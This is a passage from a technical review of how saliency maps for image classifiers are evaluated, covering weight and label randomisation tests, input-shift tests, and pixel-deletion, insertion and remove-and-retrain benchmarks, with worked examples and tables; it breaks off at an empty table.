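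They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a network's dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works for testing a specific suspicion but not for mapping a whole photograph.

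*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The theorem relies on there being equally good models that use different features. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the theorem is a reason not to generalise from one network's map to every network trained on the same images. It matters less for explaining one particular network.

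### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested maps by changing the numbers that represent each image. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of a set of handwritten digits, so that values ran from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, then adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel the shift exactly. The new network gives every digit the same output as before, so they argue that its maps should be the same too.

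The gradient passes this test because the shift doesn't affect any derivative. Guided backpropagation also passes, even though its maps largely copy the image, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. Gradient times input fails. If we subtract 1 from both pixels of the two-pixel network and adjust the biases, class A's logit and gradient stay at 1.5 and (−2.7, 2.1). But the image is now (0, 1), so gradient times input changes from (−2.7, 4.2) to (0, 2.1).

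Integrated gradients fails with a baseline of all zeros and passes with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues define as the lowest pixel value in the dataset. When they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, it failed with both baselines. They could also choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in a digit's gradient-times-input map.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline shifts with the images and the zero baseline doesn't. The zero baseline is a black image for the original digits and a white one for the shifted digits, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. If the baseline shifts by the same amount as the image, integrated gradients gives the same scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved this for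 a family of methods that includes the one behind integrated gradients. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists the property as an axiom and illustrates it with a model that takes temperature as an input, where the scores shouldn't depend on the units.

The objection seems right, and it applies to the checkerboard too, because the counterpart of a black image is then a checkerboard. Kindermans and colleagues' test is still a useful warning about practice. Software often rescales images before a network receives them, so "a baseline of zero" may mean black, grey or white, and gradient times input implicitly uses zero as its reference.

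### Unstated choices

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, by Sarpong and Commey, traces many of these failures to choices that researchers leave unstated. It names five: what counts as the absence of a feature, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, how to alter the input, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. If two methods differ in these choices, a disagreement between their maps may reflect only the choices and not the network. Sarpong and Commey therefore regard dependence on a baseline as a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one.

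This accounts well for the disputes over saturation and shifted inputs, where people compared answers to different questions. It helps less with a plain gradient map, which has no baseline or path. For that map, the most important choices are which output to differentiate and whether to take absolute values.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. It includes whether they are explaining a logit, a probability or something else, and whether the picture shows signed or absolute scores. It also includes the baseline, the size of any approximation error, the results of at least one randomisation test, and measures of faithfulness and stability. Sarpong and Commey don't rank the methods by performance.

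A study can follow the checklist and still explain the wrong quantity. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples of good reporting, a researcher applies integrated gradients to the logit of an image classifier's predicted class. The softmax argument applies to that map too, because adding the same function to every logit could change the map completely without changing any prediction.

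## Tests that scramble the network's weights or labels

Randomisation tests directly measure how much a trained network's weights shape its maps, which the proofs about random networks don't settle. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two of these tests in 2018, one that scrambles the weights and one that scrambles the training labels. If scrambling leaves a map nearly the same, the map carried little information about what the network had learned.

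### Scrambling the weights

In the cascading version of the weight test, the researchers replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and recompute the map. They then scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, they scramble one layer at a time and leave the others trained. This shows which layers the map depends on.

Their main network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions include the right class for 93.9% of test images. They scrambled it block by block in 17 stages. They also trained two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One had two convolutional layers and classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, and the other had only fully connected layers and reached 98.7%. They repeated the tests with Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

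They compared maps using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and computed it with both signed scores and absolute values. For ImageNet they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two maps, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each region (HOG). When they compared 50 gradient maps with random noise, every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

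The gradient map and Grad-CAM passed because they changed as the scrambling progressed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any network or dataset, whichever layers were random. One Inception v4 network was trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

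Whether gradient times input and integrated gradients pass this test depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

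Multiplying by the image explains much of this. Suppose ink covers a fifth of a digit image, every other pixel is zero, and the trained and scrambled networks have unrelated gradients. Gradient times input is then zero on the background in both maps, so both rank every ink pixel above every background pixel when signs are ignored. The rank correlation is about 0.98 for the absolute scores and zero for the signed scores. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied an image by random vectors. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that the multiplication carries the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are, and that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

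Before the full paper appeared, Adebayo and three colleagues reported in a shorter one, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the maps from integrated gradients differ clearly if their signs are kept. The full paper therefore reports results with and without signs. A user who looks only at brightness can still mistake a scrambled network's map for a trained network's.

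Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps changed visibly, but by SSIM they stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

### Training on the wrong labels

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps are the same for both networks, they cannot explain how images relate to their labels. The researchers give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

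The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps also changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see. An analyst could easily mistake these maps for a sensible explanation, even though the network had learned nothing that would help it recognise a new digit.

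A network that memorises scrambled labels may also learn different filters, so this test doesn't isolate the layers that choose a class. It does show that a network can produce a convincing map without learning to classify images correctly.

### Why random filters find edges

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no classifier or training. Its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had barely changed after scrambling. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter, so a viewer can easily mistake a map of edges for an explanation of the network's prediction.

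To explain the resemblance, they analysed a network with one three-by-three filter, a ReLU and an output that sums all the units. Each pixel's derivative is the sum of the weights connecting it to units that are on. In a uniform area all the units are in the same state, so all the derivatives are equal. At an edge some units may switch off, which changes the derivatives.

In a one-dimensional example of this, each unit adds its own pixel to the pixel on its right and subtracts the pixel on its left. The table shows part of a longer row in which brightness drops from 5 to 1.

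| | Bright | Bright | Bright | Dark | Dark | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit before the ReLU | 5 | 5 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bright and dark areas both have a derivative of 1, and only the pixels near the edge differ. This filter misses an edge that goes from dark to bright, because every unit stays on. A network with many filters would detect most edges.

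These derivatives are the true gradient, so the plain gradient can also mark edges without training. In this network, the plain gradient is identical to guided backpropagation and the Hendrycks-Gimpel map because the output sends a signal of exactly 1 back to every unit. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to deeper networks, but don't prove it.

A saliency map can look like an edge detector's output and still be faithful, because a network that recognises birds by their outlines should have a map full of edges. The comparison shows only that a person cannot tell by looking whether the edges come from the network's training or from the photograph.

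### What a pass shows

A faithful map must pass the test, because a map that ignores the weights cannot describe what the network learned in training. But passing is not enough, because a map can depend on the weights without describing what they do. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the weights and draw a map of noise. Scrambling the weights would change the noise completely, so the program would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also notes that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

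The weight test also doesn't measure class sensitivity. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) proposed a separate measure for it in *There and Back Again*. They found that, in networks trained on ImageNet and on another photograph collection, features closer to the input layer distinguish less between classes. A map could therefore depend heavily on trained filters and still be nearly the same for every class.

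A faithful map can fail these tests if scrambling a layer barely changes how the network behaves, because the map should then barely change either. The later disputes are largely about how often scrambling has so little effect on the network.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that ordinary image collections make the test unreliable. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map should mark it too. The two maps would then agree even if the saliency method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs, with one large object in the centre, may have the same problem.

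In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher uses for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the change in the map over several possible tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [map(x, network trained on task t) − map(x, random network)] × P(t | x)

P(t | x) is the probability of task t given the image x. They then designed tasks on which a random network and a trained one should respond to different things.

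In one task they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. For a complete digit, the guided backpropagation map from this network differed clearly from a random network's map. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify which shape, if any, had been added, and another learned to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the gradient each highlighted the object that the network needed for its task.

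They also put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one of them determining the label. They fine-tuned an 18-layer network on these pairs until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both methods marked only the espresso, whereas maps from a random network and from the network before fine-tuning marked both halves.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. Their experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and success on an artificial task doesn't help someone who wants to explain a prediction about an ordinary photograph. The results also fit the account of Nie and colleagues, in which trained convolutional filters remove parts of the image from the map.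 Fine-tuning could have trained the filters to remove the baboon.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more narrowly that a failure shows a problem with a particular combination of method and task. The network's architecture alone can produce something that looks like an explanation. That is still a serious warning for anyone using the same combination.

### Noise and scrambling from the top

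Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight test and tests that hide parts of the image rank methods in almost opposite order. They used the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and the convolutional networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test. But when they replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients at identifying regions that mattered to the prediction.

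They give two explanations. One is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance on average, so this factor is close to zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically that they resemble noise. Some of the gradient's apparent advantage may come from this.

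The other explanation is that the scrambling starts with the top layers. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on that patch. A faithful map should therefore give it a low score both before and after the top layers are scrambled. When Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still gave high scores to the outline of a fish and low scores to the surface of a lake.

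Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit combines two groups of activations with random weights, and the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in the other. If both groups have the same number of activations, the theorem of Binder and colleagues implies that the smaller ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output. The bound rises to 25% if there are a hundred times as many small activations as large ones. The theorem covers a single unit, and the argument for whole networks rests on experiments.

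ResNets complicate these tests further because their skip connections copy activations past the scrambled layers. In a 34-layer ResNet, the logits before and after scrambling one late layer were strongly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether a map responds to scrambling, not to rank methods by how much their maps respond. This is sound advice, but their own comparison isn't neutral either. Blurring changes detailed regions most, so guided backpropagation, which tends to mark those regions, might do well without identifying evidence for a particular class. They acknowledge that hiding regions creates unnatural images and that the results depend on how the regions are hidden.

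### Attempts to repair the test

Two of the same researchers, working with others, tried to remove these faults in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024). One version they proposed averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with the map from the scrambled network. They also scrambled the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers could not preserve the original pattern.

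Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably less sensitive to the weights but barely affected guided backpropagation, as expected from the argument about noise. However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on an 18-layer ResNet. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

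Their other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into a histogram and measures the histogram's entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. The method's result is the relative rise in entropy when all the weights become random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

This measure ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. However, a histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so scrambling could move every score to a different pixel without changing the map's entropy. A map that is already noisy also has less room to become noisier. The reversal is therefore a reason to distrust the rankings, but not good evidence that guided backpropagation is the more faithful method.

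Hedström and colleagues also checked whether each version of the test gave stable results after small disturbances and detected large ones, with 1 as a perfect score. On VGG-16, the original scored between 0.52 and 0.65 and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.69. In some settings, the entropy version ranked Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad slightly below random maps. They concluded that the maps from every method they examined, including guided backpropagation, change at least somewhat with the weights, and that no single measure is enough to judge an explanation.

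### The test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the test widely. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it as a measure of fidelity, alongside Hedström and colleagues' variants. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and uses the test only as a complementary check. Scrambling the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 barely changed the maps from SplitLRP, the paper's own method, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The gradient map's similarity scores were between 0.19 and 0.42.

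The procedure now varies a good deal. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation. A map that kept its pattern but reversed every sign would therefore count as unchanged.

The result of a scrambling test can depend heavily on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested vision transformers, not convolutional networks. After complete scrambling, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map, which looks like a clear failure of the test. But only 10.9% of the highest-scoring tenth of image patches were the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

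*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on 40 images of apple leaves. The table gives the average rank correlation with the original map as more of the network's weights are randomized.

| Scrambled so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Last feature block as well | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Next four blocks as well | 0.15 | 0.23 |
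| Next four blocks as well | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because its maps reflect low-level image structure. That may be right, but Binder and colleagues would expect a less noisy map to stay similar while the lower layers are still trained. The sharp drop in SmoothGrad's correlation once the scrambling reaches those layers fits their explanation too. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that smoother versions of the gradient map pass the test because the plain gradient does.

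### Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* against trying to explain AI systems by reverse-engineering their neurons and circuits. They list saliency maps among several techniques that produced early excitement and later disappointment. As evidence against saliency maps in general, they write that the maps barely changed when researchers set layers to random values, which suggests that the maps don't capture what the trained model has learned.

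They attribute this finding to "a 2020 paper" without naming it in the text. The description best fits *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which appeared in 2018. Later references vary in the date they give it, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) also gives 2020. They may instead mean *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a later paper by Adebayo and others. Yona and Greenfeld cite both papers for the view that guided backpropagation is less suitable for finding faults in a model.

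If they mean the 2018 paper, its results don't support such a broad conclusion. The finding is true of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, but the gradient map and Grad-CAM passed the same test. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe "saliency maps" as one method, but their only illustrated example is guided backpropagation. The caption to that example on the website of AI Frontiers, which published the article, suggests that the technique is "not explaining anything". Even this narrower claim goes further than the evidence, since guided backpropagation did respond to training on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks.

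The gradient map passed the test, which indicates that it depends on what the network has learned. The test doesn't establish that the highest-scoring pixels are the ones the network used, and noise may have made the pass look more decisive than it was.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 map is derived from guided backpropagation, so the criticism is more relevant to it than to the plain gradient. But Adebayo and colleagues did not test this map, and neither did the later studies that re-examined their tests. Since it keeps both of guided backpropagation's conditions, it would probably do badly on the cascading test too.

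The Hendrycks-Gimpel map might even do worse, because it ignores the sizes of the signals. In the two-pixel network, replacing a class's three output weights with random ones, equally likely to be positive or negative, leaves this map exactly the same one time in eight. The gradient map and guided backpropagation would almost never stay exactly the same.

In a network as large as VGG-16, some signs would almost certainly change, so a real test would have to measure how similar the maps remain. It should compare signed scores and include paired photographs like the espresso and the baboon, so that a failure would be evidence against the map and not just the choice of images.

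## Tests that delete the highlighted pixels

A deletion test changes the image and keeps the network fixed, whereas a randomisation test changes the network. If a map correctly marks the pixels behind a prediction, removing them should destroy the prediction sooner than removing others would. This is closer to the definition of faithfulness than randomisation is, because it measures how the network responds to the pixels themselves. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, and most disputes about these tests stem from this replacement.

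### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each photograph into regions nine pixels square and worked through them in order:

1. They computed a map for the class that the network predicted and ranked the regions by their scores.
2. They replaced the highest-ranked region with random colours and ran the network again.
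3. They did the same with the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and so on.

They used random colours because a region that matters should lower the score whatever replaces it. They compared gradient maps, the deconvolutional network and LRP with a random order, on 5,040 images from each of two photograph collections. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drop in the predicted class's probability f over L steps:

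AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(original image) − f(image after k steps)], for k = 1 to L

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the version that most later studies use. Its deletion score is the area under the probability curve as the important pixels are removed, so smaller is better. Its insertion score is the area under the curve as they are added, so larger is better.

Suppose a photograph of a boat has four equal regions: hull, sail, water and sky. One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse. The table gives the probability of "boat" after each deletion.

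| Regions deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sky first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.675 |

Each step is a strip a quarter wide, so its area is a quarter of the average of its heights at the two ends. The hull-first map's total area is ¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30. The AOPC is 0.56 for the hull-first map and 0.26 for the other. If insertion uses the same filler, adding the hull first produces the same images as deleting the sky first, in reverse order, so the hull-first map has an insertion area of 0.675 and does better on both measures.

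Both curves depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, and they measure contribution relative to the filler, not sensitivity. In the two-pixel network, the gradient map for class A ranks the first pixel above the second, but setting the first pixel to zero raises the logit, while setting the second to zero lowers it. The gradient map would therefore fail a deletion test on this logit. A map that kept the signs of the derivatives would rank the second pixel first and pass.

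### Damage or missing evidence

If the probability falls, the deleted pixels may have carried the evidence, or the network may be failing because it was not trained on photographs with holes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

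Insertion is more exposed to this problem because it starts from a blank image. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers it for this reason. The same paper points out that deletion favours maps that pick out a few decisive spots, while insertion favours maps that spread their scores more widely and so bring in secondary evidence early.

### Removing pixels and retraining

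Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain (ROAR). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. The replaced pixels are then familiar to the new networks at test time, so accuracy should fall steeply only if the map highlighted information that the networks can't do without.

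They did this for 18 saliency methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), training five ResNet-50s for each altered dataset. The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector. Neither uses the network, so any useful saliency method should beat both.

The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averaged the maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the scores in those maps, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. Both did far better than random on all three datasets.

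The three combinations are closely related, because the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. SmoothGrad keeps only the average, in which positive and negative scores cancel. VarGrad discards the average and still does well, so the useful information in this test seems to come from how much a pixel's score varies.

Hooker and colleagues' formula for the plain gradient keeps the derivatives' signs, whereas Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values. Taking absolute values probably wouldn't have made the gradient map beat the random ranking. The 18 variants include squared scores, which rank derivatives in the same order as absolute values, and only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking.

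*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, with similar results for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When either method was used to select pixels for deletion, retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did clearly better.

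### What retraining measures

ROAR tests new networks, which may not rely on the same features as the network that the maps describe. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the map may still be right. A network might recognise buses by their wheels, and a retrained one could learn to use the windows once the wheels are deleted. A map that correctly marked the wheels would then score badly until the windows were deleted too.

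An experiment that Hooker and colleagues ran to justify retraining also illustrates this problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the deletions reached the informative features. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score.

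But all 16 features in this dataset share a source of random noise. A fitted linear model will generally use the uninformative features to subtract that noise from the informative ones, so deleting the uninformative features brings the noise back. ROAR correctly shows that a model can learn the task without them, but a saliency map is supposed to describe the original model, which did use them.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identifies another fault in these tests, since the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A perfect map highlights the object, so the test deletes it and leaves a grey hole. A retrained network can still tell the side from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the perfect map gets the worst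 possible score.

They describe the leak with an identity from information theory. C is the class, M is the mask that records which pixels are gone, x′ is the altered image, and I is the information that one quantity gives about another:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. In the left-or-right task with a visible hole, the terms are 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough to classify every image. If the filler makes the hole undetectable, the terms are 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and the test scores the perfect map correctly.

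Their fix, called remove and debias (ROAD), therefore fills the holes with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes it hard to tell which pixels were removed. They found that this filler let them skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. It also made the rankings of saliency methods more consistent. Previously, the order of integrated gradients and two smoothed variants depended on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first.

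A consistent ranking can still be wrong. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. For example, when the CIFAR-10 study used ROAR, its own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed its maps, and then the two did about equally well. Plain gradient maps are speckled, so this bias may explain part of their poor results.

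### Whether the measures agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, evaluated the deletion tests themselves. They trained a network with six convolutional layers to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and used four saliency methods and an edge detector to make maps for all 10,000 test images. They deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, by replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

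The ranking of the methods depended on the colour used to replace deleted pixels. When the most important pixels were deleted first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with random colours. The gradient map tied with deep Taylor decomposition under one of these fillers and beat it under the other. The order of deletion affected the ranking even more. When the least important pixels were deleted first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input did worst.

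Tomsett and colleagues explain part of this reversal by what each deletion order removes from the image. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little that helps to classify the image. Replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but doesn't remove it. An edge detector can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the deletion order, even though it doesn't use the network.

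They also used Krippendorff's α to check whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. An α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of images may therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to which map to trust for a given image.

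The measures also correlated weakly with one another. A good map should have a high AOPC when the most important pixels are deleted first and a low one when the least important are deleted first, so the two scores should correlate negatively if the measures agree. They instead correlated positively, at 0.28 for the gradient map and 0.77 for SHAP. This suggests that both measures partly reflect how fragile the prediction is, since the predicted class of some images changes whichever pixels are deleted first.

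Tomsett and colleagues used one small network to illustrate that such measures can be unreliable, and did not claim that they always are.

### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

More recent work shows that the choice of filler still matters. Poolpol and colleagues used a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. The model was right on 57% of the 116 test samples. They made maps with seven methods and hid patches of the scans in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: far darker than anything in the scans, far brighter, or equal to the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer leave the patch out of its calculations. The table gives some of the deletion areas, where lower is better.

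| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the methods score almost the same as a random order, and HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, HiResCAM is clearly better than random. The areas under the curve for black patches are all close to one third, roughly what a three-class model would score if it ignored the scan, so the patches probably ruined the prediction almost at once, wherever they were.

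The same two methods ranked highest under all four choices, so the test is somewhat informative. But an ordinary convolutional network has no equivalent of attention masking. Its filters process whatever replaces the deleted pixels, so researchers who test its maps have to choose a filler.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that part of a method's advantage can come from explaining a particular class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. They conclude that researchers should compare class-specific maps separately from maps that ignore the class.

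### A high score through different features

Even a map whose highlighted pixels fully control the prediction may not show how the network reached it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) presents an algorithm that searches for the pixel ranking that gives each photograph the best insertion curve. The table compares this algorithm with ordinary methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network.

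| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.395 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Optimised for insertion | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

The optimised maps have by far the best insertion scores, but they look like scattered fragments. To find out why they scored so well, Zhang and McMillan looked for the feature maps in the last convolutional block that supported the original prediction. They switched these off one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the class's probability most, until the probability for the intact photograph had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still off.

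On VGG-16, the optimised maps kept 79% of their insertion score, while the other methods Zhang and McMillan list kept between 36% and 42%. Switching off the same number of random feature maps left every method's score almost unchanged. With the optimised maps, the network was therefore reaching the right class largely through features it had not needed for the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. When they ran the same optimisation on a black image, VGG-16 predicted the requested class 94.7% of the time.

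The loophole is in the insertion test. On ImageNet, the optimised maps had the worst deletion scores of all the methods compared, so running both tests would have raised suspicion. There is no reason to think that gradient maps benefit from the loophole to the same degree, since their formula is not designed to produce a high insertion score. The finding counts mainly against optimising a map for a good score and then citing that score as evidence of faithfulness. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that their own check has a similar weakness, because switching off feature maps can put the network into an unnatural internal state, much as deleting pixels makes an unnatural image.

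### Nine measures on the same maps

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine measures. They mainly wanted to know whether integrated gradients improves when a generative model supplies the path from baseline to image, and found no consistent improvement. Their own alternative averages integrated gradients over 16 baselines of random noise.

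Their comparison also includes the plain gradient and guided backpropagation on the same networks. The table shows five of the measures for ResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. "Correlation" compares the scores of random groups of input values with the drop in the prediction when those values are replaced. "Localisation" is the share of photographs in which the highest score falls inside the box around the object. "Class similarity" compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class chosen at random, and 1 means the maps are identical.

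| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation | Localisation | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
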